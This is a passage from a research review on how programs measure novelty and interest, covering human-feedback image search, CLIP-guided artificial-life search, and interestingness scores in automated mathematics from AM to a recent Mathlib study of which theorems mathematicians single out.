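Ding and colleagues normally spread the questions over four rounds, because early candidates are poor and differ in ways that stop mattering later. When they asked all 1,000 questions about random candidates at the start, the arm's coverage fell from 60 to 34 percent. Reversing a fifth of the answers at random lowered coverage to 38 percent, while reversing a twentieth had little effect.

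The researchers then used the method to get more varied pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. This time the answers came from DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgments of about 20,000 sets of three images. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the search produced bears of different sizes in landscapes that ranged from rocky to green.

For 100 prompts, Ding and colleagues asked 50 people each to compare 16 of these pictures with 16 of the generator's ordinary pictures, selected for how well they matched the prompt. People found the new set more varied in 67 percent of comparisons and the ordinary set in 25 percent. They preferred the new set in 58 percent and the ordinary set in 32 percent.

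This is one of the few experiments in which a program pursued a measure of novelty and people then judged what it had found. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the human judgments were responsible. People compared the new pictures only with ordinary output, so a search using some other measure of variety might have pleased them as much. They also didn't always prefer the more varied set. When the pictures were of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found the new set more varied, but more than half preferred the ordinary one.

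### A pretrained model's sense of difference

Another way to avoid asking people is to use a model that has already learned from what people put online. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, do this with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into vectors so that a picture is close to a description that fits it. Their method, ASAL, can search in three ways:

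- **For a target.** The researcher writes a prompt, and the program looks for a simulation whose picture is close to it. With "one cell" followed by "two cells", it found rules that make a cell copy itself.
- **For lasting novelty.** The program looks for a simulation that keeps producing pictures unlike its earlier ones.
- **For variety.** The program looks for a set of simulations that are each far from their nearest neighbour.

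The search for lasting novelty minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\,\langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\Big]$$

where $z_T$ is CLIP's vector for the picture at time $T$, and the brackets measure the similarity of two vectors. This is close to the formula for novelty search with a single neighbour, but CLIP supplies the features. If CLIP gives all screens of television static similar vectors, a simulation that produces static will score badly.

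Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in a family that includes the Game of Life, which ranked in the top 5 percent. The Game of Life has fascinated people for decades, so a low rank would have counted against the scoring method. But the top 5 percent contains about 13,000 rules, and one famous example is little evidence of whether people would find the others interesting.

In Lenia, the search for variety found many new patterns that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. Kumar and colleagues also ran this search with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, and with raw pixels in place of CLIP. They thought CLIP's results were slightly closer to human ideas of variety than DINOv2's, and that both were much better than those from pixels. They compared the results qualitatively, without using people's ratings.

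The researchers argue more generally that patterns CLIP represents as novel will also be novel to a human observer, because models trained on large amounts of natural data often represent things much as people do. Lenia's patterns are very different from such data, so the resemblance may be weaker there. The researchers also left the most flexible kind of simulation out of the search for lasting novelty, because they suspected it would not produce meaningful structure. This suggests that CLIP's measure of difference works best when the simulation itself rules out most ways of exploiting it.

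*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses a model to write the prompts. Gemma-3, a small Google model that can read images, proposes a target, ASAL searches for it in Lenia, and Gemma-3 then proposes another.

### What it costs to ask

Asking people to judge every rule would be slow, since one person spending five seconds on each rule that CLIP scored would need 15 days without a break. Money is less of a problem. Ding and colleagues paid their raters a cent per comparison, so getting the 10,000 answers they took from DreamSim from people instead would have cost $100. But the search would have had to pause for each round of answers.

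People can also judge only what the search shows them. If none of the groups in HOLMES contains anything a user likes, no score will help much. The user would at least notice this, but a borrowed model can fail without anyone noticing. For one prompt about a city, the search that used DreamSim produced both day and night scenes but little other visible variety. Ding and colleagues found the problem by looking at the pictures, and they suspect that DreamSim had not learned to tell different cityscapes apart.

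*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model's judgments to search for varied opinions and stories. The paper's co-authors and some of their colleagues checked the results without knowing which method had produced each text, but their tastes may not be typical.

The question matters as much as who answers it. People can easily say which of two pictures is more like a third, and a program trained on their answers learns to ignore differences that nobody sees. But people see many differences they don't care about, such as the exact shade of a wall. HOLMES lets the user say which kinds of pattern they would like more of, which is much closer to saying what interests them, but so far a classifier has given all the answers in place of a person.

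## Scores of interest in programs that invent mathematics

Programs that search for new mathematics have the same problem as programs that search Lenia. There are infinitely many true statements and nearly all of them are dull, so a program needs a score to choose which ones to pursue. Researchers have been writing such scores for fifty years.

### AM's rules of interest

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician, for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM had no goal and started with sets and operations on sets. It relied on 243 hand-written rules, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025). Some of these rules rated how interesting each concept was. According to Gangloff, a concept's rating could depend on how many examples it had, or on its links to concepts that AM already rated highly. The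 ratings determined what AM explored next.

One line of exploration led from sets to numbers and arithmetic, and from there to divisibility and primes. A prime has as few divisors as a number above 1 can have, and AM also looked at the opposite extreme. If $d(n)$ is the number of divisors of $n$, so that $d(12)=6$, the "maximally divisible" numbers are

$$\{\,n : d(m) < d(n) \text{ for every } m < n\,\}$$

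The set begins 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48, 60. AM factored such numbers into primes and found a regularity. One easily seen pattern is that a larger prime never appears more often than a smaller one, as in $60 = 2^2 \times 3 \times 5$. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), a version of one chapter of the thesis, Lenat reports developing a small theory of these numbers. It later turned out that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915.

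Lenat had not wanted AM to spend time on these numbers. In a passage that the 1978 version omits, he recalls that he "knew" primes were far more valuable. AM's rules gave several reasons to continue, including that the numbers had a simple definition and were neither very common nor very rare. AM rated the numbers as more interesting than Lenat did at first, and he later came to agree with its ratings.

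More often they led to nothing useful. AM invented an operation called Insert-o-Equal, which checks whether two things are equal and puts the answer, true or false, into a set. It also composed the operation Compose with itself, then did the same to the result, producing an operation that needs five other operations as input and has almost no use. Lenat judged that a mathematician might have considered 130 of the roughly 200 new concepts, including about two dozen significant ones. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers".

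AM's own ratings mostly matched Lenat's verdicts, with the losers ending up far below the winners in all but two cases. But Lenat both wrote the rules and sorted the concepts, so this match between a computed score and human judgement is less impressive than it would be if someone else had done the sorting.

### How much AM discovered by itself

Lenat recognized that an author who knew a result might unconsciously write rules that led to it, so he counted an idea as new only if neither he, as AM's author, nor its user had known it. The two ideas that passed this test were maximally divisible numbers and a use in geometry for Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM found that adding two angles with a prime number of degrees (counting 0 and 1 as prime) can come within one degree of any angle up to 180 degrees.

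He also called the rules "compiled hindsight", because they came from mathematicians, and acknowledged that the best examples of AM's work needed a person to complete them. When a user told AM that sets were more interesting than numbers, it kept to elementary facts about finite sets and never reached infinite ones.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider complaint that AI researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure despite its performance. This is a serious problem for learning about interest from AM, because its successes can't be evidence for a particular rule if nobody can tell which rules produced them. Lenat agreed with the general complaint, and attributed much of AM's power to its ability to write and test tiny programs, which has more to do with how AM built concepts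 than with how it rated them.

Later programs used fewer criteria and stated them more clearly. HR, from 2000, scored concepts and conjectures by novelty, surprisingness, applicability and comprehensibility. In the version that Tsoukalas and colleagues rebuilt, applicability is the share of known cases that fit a concept, and comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct the concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, "is prime" has an applicability of 0.4, while "is equal to itself" has an applicability of 1. Graffiti, from 1988, made conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines) by comparing numerical properties across a large collection of them. It kept a conjecture only if earlier ones did not already imply it. For example, once it had conjectured that one property never exceeds another, it would reject the conjecture that the first never exceeds the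 second plus one. This test removes redundant conjectures, but the ones that remain can still be dull.

### Conjectures just within reach

Minimo, from 2024, scores conjectures by difficulty instead of hand-written criteria. It starts with the axioms of some part of mathematics and an untrained language model, which both invents conjectures and tries to prove them. When the model writes a conjecture, the program allows only symbols that can lead to a well-formed statement, so its conjectures are well formed even before training. When it attempts a proof, the model guides a tree search, which tries many sequences of steps and concentrates on the most promising. Training then pushes the model towards conjectures that are hard for its current prover but still provable, so the conjectures have to get harder as the prover improves.

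Take arithmetic with $S(y)$ for the number after $y$, and with addition defined by $x + 0 = x$ and $x + S(y) = S(x + y)$. If the model proposes

$$x + 0 = x$$

the proof is immediate and the conjecture is too easy. Suppose it proposes this instead:

$$0 + x = x$$

The definition alone no longer proves the statement, so the prover needs induction, which means showing that the statement holds for 0 and that it holds for $S(x)$ whenever it holds for $x$. A prover that has only begun to use induction might succeed in one attempt out of twenty, which makes this a good conjecture to train on. After enough training it would succeed every time, and the model would have to propose a different conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture would not be useful at this stage, because the prover would never succeed.

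This reward avoids the noisy TV problem because a proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so the agent can't earn a reward for a false statement. But a statement can be hard to prove even when its proof needs no insight. Suppose a prover gets each step of a routine calculation right 90 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a 30-step calculation about 4 percent of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 99 percent per step, its success rate will be the same on a calculation of about 315 steps. A real tree search can recover from mistakes, so the figures would differ, but the conjecturer could still keep up the difficulty by making calculations longer, much as OMNI's hypothetical agent keeps rearranging silverware.

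Gangloff objects that a theorem's difficulty depends as much on the prover as on the theorem. The statement $0 + x = x$ is hard only for a prover that is still learning induction, and someone who has long known that adding zero changes nothing will hardly find it interesting. Minimo also can't introduce new definitions, as Tsoukalas and colleagues point out, whereas AM's best idea, despite the program's faults, was a definition.

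### Filtering out contrived conjectures

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, apply a similar idea to a language model that has already had ordinary training. One model again serves as both conjecturer and prover. They aim to improve the prover, which otherwise stops improving because it finds too few correct proofs to learn from. A verifier checks the prover's proofs, and the correct ones are used to train it. The conjecturer trains on earlier conjectures that the prover can prove, but only rarely, and that pass *STP*'s "elegancy filters".

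Difficulty alone would not be enough to measure interest. Suppose a prover succeeds 30 percent of the time on each of three unrelated statements. If the conjecturer joins them with "and", and the prover has to prove all three in one attempt, its success rate drops to about 3 percent. The joined statement is barely provable but adds nothing to its parts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) also join statements this way, to show how fast dull truths multiply. If a program starts with ten statements and joins every pair at each round, it has roughly 100 statements after one round, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. They call this the silliest example and say it shows how little of an AI's output people would want to hear about.

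Filtering for elegance makes sense as a remedy, but it only removes conjectures, and those that remain may not be varied. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on specific topics even when the seed statements are diverse. Rewarding difficulty doesn't push the conjecturer towards new topics as long as the current one still yields statements of the right difficulty.

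*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) compares both systems and examines when such a loop can expand the set of theorems that a prover can prove. That set could keep growing even if people found none of the new theorems interesting.

### Learning a score from a textbook

Tsoukalas and colleagues use a program to search for a score instead of choosing one themselves, and they select scores that help an agent rediscover more known mathematics. Their environment, FERMAT, extends HR. The agent starts with a few definitions and applies rules that create new definitions and conjectures, and an automatic prover tests the conjectures. For example, one rule turns "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there is some $z$ for which $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", which means that $x$ divides $y$.

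The agent earns 1 point whenever it creates something on a list of known mathematics and nothing otherwise. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The researchers made another list of 67 items for a finite field with 27 elements, which has its own addition and multiplication.

EvoAbstract, their search method, represents each score of interest as a short Python program. In each round, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, is given some of the best programs so far and generates new ones. Each new program guides the agent in 16 runs, and the programs that lead to the most rediscoveries become examples for later rounds. Every eight rounds, the language model also picks out useful pieces of code for a library that later programs can use. The researchers compared EvoAbstract with FunSearch, the same method without the library.

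| Score guiding the agent | Starting from zero and "next number" | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| HR's applicability | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

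(Figures are the average number of listed items rediscovered in a 60-second run. For FunSearch and EvoAbstract, they are averages over the best program from each of four searches.)

Evolving the scores helped a great deal when the agent started from basic arithmetic or worked in the finite field, but only a little when it started from almost nothing. EvoAbstract's library made no clear difference. Its lead over FunSearch from basic arithmetic was small compared with the variation between its four searches, and FunSearch did better in the other two settings. Even the best result covered only 13 percent of the number theory list, though the agent had only a minute.

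Comprehensibility was the best of HR's measures, perhaps because introductory textbooks are full of simple concepts. The poor result for novelty is harder to interpret, because the formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues give is highest for the least novel concepts. It calculates the fraction of existing entities that have the same examples as the new one. If their program used the formula as published, the result is not evidence against novelty.

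The agent rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function $d(n)$ that had led AM to its maximally divisible numbers. When it started from basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes, but by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could do little with the primes. It also had trouble with the list's conjectures, probably because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than a definition. One of the best scores gave far too high a value to "equals", which was useful at the beginning but later filled the theory with redundant or empty statements.

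Gangloff describes this measure of interest as learned from the system's own exploration, independently of what humans select. That description seems unfair, since people wrote the textbook and the researchers chose the list from it. The list ties the scores to human taste more directly than Minimo's reward does. But the researchers used it both to select the programs and to evaluate them, so the results don't show whether a score that works on this list would also find what people value in an unfamiliar field.

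The list also limits which results the scores can be trained to rate highly. An agent that proved an important theorem nobody had thought of would get zero, the same as for Insert-o-Equal. It would also get zero for the maximally divisible numbers, unless the textbook included them. A score might still lead to good new mathematics if new results resemble old ones in the features it measures. Counting rediscoveries can't test this, because it only covers results people already have.

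### Long calculations and short proofs

Patel and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a theorem is interesting when its proof is long compared with its statement. This ratio reflects people's admiration for simple questions that take a lot of work to answer. A score based on difficulty alone would reward joining statements together, but the ratio penalises this because joining lengthens the statement as well as the proof. In Gangloff's measurements, the ratio alone ranked a theorem that mathematicians had singled out above another theorem about two thirds of the time.

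But Gangloff points out that a routine computation can also have a short statement and a long proof. For example, the sum of the first 1,000 primes is 3,682,913. A proof written out in full has to show that each of the thousand numbers is prime, rule out every number in between and add up the primes. An agent rewarded for the ratio could go on to the first 1,001 primes, whose sum is 3,690,840, and then to the first million. The proofs would get much longer while the statements gained only a few digits. As with Yudkowsky's encryption device, the agent would get the highest scores by producing endless material that nobody wants.

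Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes shows the opposite problem. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore all be missing from the list, so no finite list is complete. The proof is only a few lines long, so the ratio is low even though the theorem is one of the best known in mathematics.

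Novelty fails as a measure of interest in other ways. Gangloff mentions reformulations, which are highly valuable because they can shorten many proofs, but are not novel because they add no new fact. A dull generalisation is new, but its proof is a routine adaptation of an old one. An agent could produce such generalisations indefinitely, just as Lehman and Stanley's search could keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places.

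### Compression as a measure of value

Good reformulations are valuable, which suggests measuring what a result does for the rest of mathematics. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics people discover and value differs from the far larger body of valid deductions in that it compresses well. A definition gives a short name to a long expression, and later definitions can use that name. Suppose every definition is ten symbols long and each symbol is a name from the layer below. A definition in the fifth layer is still ten symbols long, but it grows to 100,000 symbols if every name is replaced with what it stands for.

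Aksenov and colleagues studied MathLib, a large library of mathematics in the formal language Lean. They found that the written length of its entries stays about the same however deeply the definitions are nested, while the fully expanded length grows roughly exponentially. This is good evidence that human mathematics is highly compressible, but weaker evidence that people value it for that reason, since the library's contributors also choose definitions that keep their work readable. They suggest measuring interest by compression in the library's network of dependencies, or with a version of PageRank, which ranks a web page highly when other highly ranked pages link to it.

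Aksenov and colleagues measure how much earlier definitions and theorems shorten a result, as Gangloff explains. Barkeshli and colleagues also want to use compression, but they propose that an agent could rank its theorems by how much each one shortens the proofs of others. This handles several of the counterexamples. The sum of the first 1,000 primes and a string of unrelated facts joined by "and" both shorten hardly any other proofs, so they would score low, while a reformulation that simplifies a whole field would score very well.

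The amount of work a theorem saves in other proofs doesn't always match how interesting people find it. The fact that $x + 0 = x$ saves a little work in an enormous number of proofs, but few people would call it one of the most interesting results in mathematics. A theorem that settles a famous problem may interest many people in the field even if it does little for other proofs.

The score also depends on which proofs the agent is trying to shorten. Barkeshli and colleagues want an agent to add its discoveries to its own knowledge and build on them. Suppose such an agent first proves 1,000 dull theorems whose proofs all repeat the same 50-line argument. It then turns that argument into a lemma and replaces each copy with a single line. This saves 48,950 lines, although the lemma is useful only for theorems that nobody wanted. Measuring compression on an existing human library would prevent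 this, but it would undervalue results that are useful mainly in mathematics people have not yet developed. Besides compression, Barkeshli and colleagues ask for independent checks on what an agent selects as its discoveries, including evaluation by people.

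## What mathematicians single out, compared with computed features and language models

Most programs that generate conjectures choose among them with a score that nobody has compared with people's choices. Such comparisons matter more now that AI proves major theorems. Gangloff argues that once machines produce results faster than anyone can read them, the hard part is choosing which to keep. The researchers who have made them asked people for ratings or looked at which results mathematicians already list, name or cite.

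### Ratings of contest problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, had 63 people online rate mathematics problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. The invitation asked people to take part only if they found such problems interesting. The 18 problems were eight from American school contests, an altered version of each, and two controls. Each person rated ten, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

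The models' average ratings agreed well with people's. R², the square of the correlation, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, with Mistral's models scoring highest. When the researchers randomly split the human raters into two halves, the average ratings of the two halves had an R² of 0.72.

Each half contains only half the raters, so its averages are noisier than the ones the models were tested against. This helps the best model appear to predict people better than other people do. With a standard correction for the noise, a perfect predictor would reach about 0.92.

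One of the controls was "What is 28 + 13?", which helped catch careless participants. Almost any rater would put it near the bottom, and one extreme item among 18 can raise a correlation considerably. The figures may therefore overstate how well the models distinguish between ordinary contest problems.

The models' interest ratings also correlated more closely with their difficulty ratings than people's did. The R² between the two ratings, calculated for each person, averaged 0.47. It was about 0.9 or higher for models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, and above 0.8 for most of the others. A program that uses one of these models to judge interest may largely be measuring difficulty, which conjecture generators such as Minimo already reward.

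The gap is probably smaller than it looks. An R² of 0.47 is a correlation of nearly 0.7. It also comes from single ratings by individuals, whereas the models' figures appear to come from averages over many answers, which are much less noisy.

Mishra and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning about contest problems they later called interesting. They suggest this length could serve as a proxy for interest. But the models also reasoned for longer about problems they rated as difficult, and the link with interest disappeared on harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

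### Matching the average but not the people

If half of a group rates a problem 30 and the other half rates it 70, a model that always answers 50 matches the average but none of the individual ratings. Mishra and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is how many points each rating would have to move, on average, to turn one set of ratings into the other. In this example it is 20.

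The ratings from two halves of the human raters differed by 9.5 points. Of the twelve models, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, came closest to the human ratings, at 12.4 points away. The other eleven were between 15.6 and 21.9 points away, with o3 the farthest.

Mistral 7B's result is probably due to randomness. A language model's temperature setting controls how much its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Mistral 7B scored 12.4 at a temperature of 1.0 but 19.0 at 0.3, where its answers vary less.

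Pooling answers from several models worked better. The researchers tried all 4,083 combinations of two or more models, and the best one (three Mistral models and o3) was 9.1 points from people. Combinations chosen on some of the problems did about as well on the rest, which suggests that the best result wasn't just luck from trying so many. The models in a pool need to differ from one another, since GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, were still 20.6 points from people when pooled.

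A single model's answers vary too little, which is unsurprising because asking one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people. A program with a single judge could therefore miss problems that some people love and others find dull.

The same limitation affects a comparison with 48 competitors at the 2024 Olympiad, who rated on a four-level scale how important each of 11 reasons was in making a problem interesting. For every reason, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most of the models, asked 50 times, used only one or two levels. Again, only Mistral models came close to the human spread.

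The competitors rated some Olympiad problems too, but most problems got only one or two ratings, too few to compare with the models' ratings. The three reasons the competitors chose most often were that the statement was simple and elegant, the solution needed no sophisticated theorems, and the solution was elegant. Surprise and unfamiliarity were also on the list but were chosen less often.

### Problems that models wrote

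Mishra and colleagues then had Mistral 7B, o3 and a Qwen model write 30 contest problems each. They removed 12 invalid ones, all by Mistral 7B, and showed 24 of the rest to 30 new participants without revealing their source. Average interest was 59 for Mistral 7B's problems, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, and the differences were not significant. The problem rated most interesting, at 83, was to count the four-digit numbers that are "balanced", meaning that the digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions.

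One of Mistral 7B's problems scored 75, the second-highest rating in its batch. It gives two pairs of equations and asks for the remainder when $d$ is divided by $i$. As printed, the equations give $d = 11.4$ and $i = 3$, so the question has no ordinary answer. People seem to have rated how interesting the problem looked, and they might have rated it differently after solving it.

The models were much worse at predicting people's ratings of these problems. The best correlation was 0.34, which could be due to chance, while every model reached at least 0.69 on the first experiment's problems. Part of the drop may come from the narrower range of problems, which included nothing as dull as 28 + 13. But a system like OMNI-EPIC, in which one language model proposes tasks and another screens them, depends on this kind of judgement.

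### Three groups of theorems in Mathlib

Instead of collecting ratings, Gangloff uses decisions that mathematicians have already made, mainly in Mathlib, the library of mathematics in Lean. The study covers 237,115 theorems that people wrote by hand, and counts a theorem as singled out in three separate ways:

- **Main results.** Each file in Mathlib can begin with notes on its main results. Contributors have marked 3,205 theorems this way.
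- **Curated lists.** Four lists link to theorems in the library, including a well-known list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named results.** The comment on a theorem calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these.

The groups barely overlap. Of all the theorems in any two groups taken together, at most a tenth belong to both.

Gangloff describes each theorem with 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how much it resembles earlier results. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, how many branches of mathematics it draws on, and its height, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath it. A theorem's score is a weighted sum:

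$$I(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(x)$$

Here $\varphi_k(x)$ is the theorem's percentile on feature $k$ among theorems in the same branch, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight. A standard statistical method finds the weights that best separate the theorems in a group from the rest, and Gangloff tests them on files not used in the fitting.

The study also uses an open Qwen language model from 2024, which rates each theorem from 0 to 9 without seeing the theorem's name.

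| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise to a language model | 0.491 | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Novelty compared with earlier results | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the proof | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features known at proof time | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
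| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

(Figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.)

### How the curiosity formulas did

Several of these features closely resemble curiosity rewards, and they predicted mathematicians' choices poorly. The surprise feature is the prediction-error reward applied to the text of a statement, with a language model making the predictions. On listed and named theorems, it gave the theorem that mathematicians had singled out the lower surprise score in about 70 percent of pairs.

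This doesn't show that mathematicians dislike surprises. Famous theorems probably appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model can predict them well even without their names. Awkward notation may also make a statement harder for the model to predict, whereas a mathematician is surprised that the statement is true. Still, an agent that used this formula to look for theorems worth naming would mostly search among the wrong theorems.

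Novelty, measured as the difference from the most similar earlier result, predicted which theorems mathematicians single out barely better than chance. Difficulty for a machine was only a slightly better predictor. An automatic prover with 32 attempts solved 8 percent of the singled-out theorems and 38 percent of randomly chosen ones, but the share of successful attempts reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56.

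The features for later use include a form of compression. If a theorem appears in $u$ later proofs, then stating it once instead of repeating its proof each time saves

$$(u-1)\times\text{length of proof} - \text{length of statement}$$

Adding this and the other measures of use to the features known at proof time changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. This counts against the idea that mathematicians single out the theorems that most shorten other proofs.

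### What the language-model judge adds

The judge did slightly worse than the full set of features when it was given only the statement. When it was also given the proof, it did about as well as the features on main results and named results, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon (the results that people teach and survey), which no feature of the theorem itself captures.

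The features' weights came from mathematicians' choices, while the judge had no such training, so the two were not compared on equal terms. The prompt also asks how interesting a result is, but explains this as how significant or central working mathematicians would consider it. Its scale runs from "a routine technical lemma" to "a famous landmark theorem", so the judge may have been estimating fame.

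Combining the features with the judge gave the best results in all three groups. A program that chose theorems this way would still make many mistakes, because contributors mark only about one theorem in 74 as a main result. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, the 2,800 or so highest-scoring theorems would include about 460 marked ones, or one in six. That is about 12 times the rate expected from choosing at random, and some of the unmarked theorems may well deserve attention too.

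### Shared and individual taste

To find out whether the three groups reflect the same taste, Gangloff fits one set of weights to all of them together and asks how much of each group's signal survives. On main results, a group's own weights reach 0.783 and the shared weights reach 0.758. Measured from chance, the share that survives is

$$\frac{0.758-0.5}{0.783-0.5} = 91\%$$

The figure is 98 percent for named results and 99 percent for curated lists. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, depend on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several branches of mathematics.

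The agreement looks closer than it is because each group helped to set the shared weights. A stricter test uses weights from one group to rank another. By the same calculation, these weights keep between 73 and 95 percent of the signal. All three groups still share most of the taste that these features can capture, though formalisers choosing main results differ noticeably from the people who name theorems.

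Gangloff fitted separate weights to each branch of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, but these did no better than weights common to all branches. On main results they did worse, presumably because each set was fitted to less data.

Individual mathematicians differ in which results they single out, though only weakly in Gangloff's data. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors stated in the introductions of their papers, split each author's work in half, and used each half to estimate how that author's weights departed from the common ones. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. Allowing for personal taste improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

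### Other libraries and ordinary papers

Mathlib's contributors might have unusual taste, so Gangloff applied the shared weights from Mathlib to two older libraries of formal mathematics, Metamath and HOL Light, using the five features that all three have in common. On Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems, the Mathlib weights reached 0.769 and Metamath's own reached 0.778. On HOL Light's theorems named after people, the Mathlib weights did better than HOL Light's own.

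The shared weights failed on results with other kinds of names. In Metamath, these are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law, and the weights ranked them below ordinary theorems, with an AUROC of 0.416. People name such laws because they use and teach them constantly, which has little to do with long proofs or deep foundations.

Prediction was weaker on ordinary research papers. Gangloff tried to predict which results the authors had stated in the introduction, using 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018. Features of the statement reached 0.529, features of the proof 0.626, and the judge 0.669. The task is harder than in Mathlib because it compares a main theorem with other theorems and propositions from the same paper, which are already a selected group. Informal proofs also omit many of the steps and references that the features depend on.

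Predicting which results later papers would cite was harder still. The features and the judge together reached 0.601, less than the 0.625 reached using only a result's label (theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma) and whether it appeared in the introduction.

A judge could succeed by remembering papers it had read in training. To rule this out, Gangloff repeated the introduction test on papers that appeared after the release of the language models, and both the judge and the features scored higher. Another test used the history of Mathlib's curated lists. Weights derived from the lists at one date ranked later additions well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge ranked them even better. However, most of the additions were classical theorems that had been famous for decades, so the result is better evidence for predicting how people maintain a list than for predicting which new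 mathematics they will value.

### Definitions and near-copies

Programs that explore mathematics have to invent definitions as well as theorems, but the method works much less well for definitions. Mathlib's notes mark 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. In identifying these, the features available at the start scored 0.609, the judge scored 0.549, and later use scored 0.677. Weights from theorems were almost useless, scoring 0.522.

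Mathematicians therefore seem to value a definition for what they can do with it afterwards. An agent can't observe those later uses when it writes the definition, and the computed features didn't help predict which definitions would become more widely used. Gangloff suggests that an agent should keep a new definition provisionally and see what it leads to. AM's maximally divisible numbers could have been kept under that rule, since AM's author came to like them only after AM had explored them.

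The method also does poorly at telling a theorem from slightly different versions of it. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, such as special cases and weaker statements, and kept the variants that a prover could prove. The task was to pick the original theorem from a group made up of it and its variants. Random guessing would succeed 21 percent of the time.

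The full set of features picked the original 55 percent of the time, but almost all of this came from features that measure how predictable a statement is from the text before it in the file. A contributor writes that text to lead up to the theorem, so it reveals which statement is the original. Without these features, the rate fell to 33 percent, and even that seems to reflect patterns in how the model wrote the variants. When Gangloff left special cases out of the training and also removed counts of a statement's arguments, the weights ranked a special case above the original theorem in 84 percent of pairs.

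This failure matters because an exploring agent would constantly produce near-copies. It is also the closest the study comes to testing the score as a goal. No agent has yet tried to maximise the score, and one that did might find easy ways to do so. For example, it could compute the sum of the first 1,000 primes by adding one prime in each lemma. The final theorem would then depend on a chain of about a thousand earlier results, and the length of that chain is the best single feature in the table.

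### Whether singled out means interesting

Gangloff assumes that mathematicians are more likely to single out a result the more interesting they find it. The paper lists several exceptions. A famous author's theorem gets more citations than an equally good one by someone unknown, and theorems are usually named after whoever found them first. Teachers choose results that are easy to prove in class, and many mathematicians cite a technical lemma only because they need it. An interesting theorem may also go unnoticed because few people read the paper it appears in.

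Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different groups. Fame influences names and citations, for instance, but it doesn't determine what a contributor marks as the main result of a file. A pattern that appears in all the groups is therefore unlikely to come from any one distortion.

Contributors often write a file's other lemmas in order to prove its main theorem, so that theorem tends to rest on a long chain of results whether or not anyone finds it interesting. This can't fully explain why height predicts main theorems, since height predicts listed and named theorems almost as well. But theorems in all three groups may have been singled out for their importance or the effort they took as much as for their interest, and the data can't distinguish these reasons.

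When asked to describe proofs, mathematicians seem to have several qualities in mind. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, found that these descriptions vary along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated in these descriptions.

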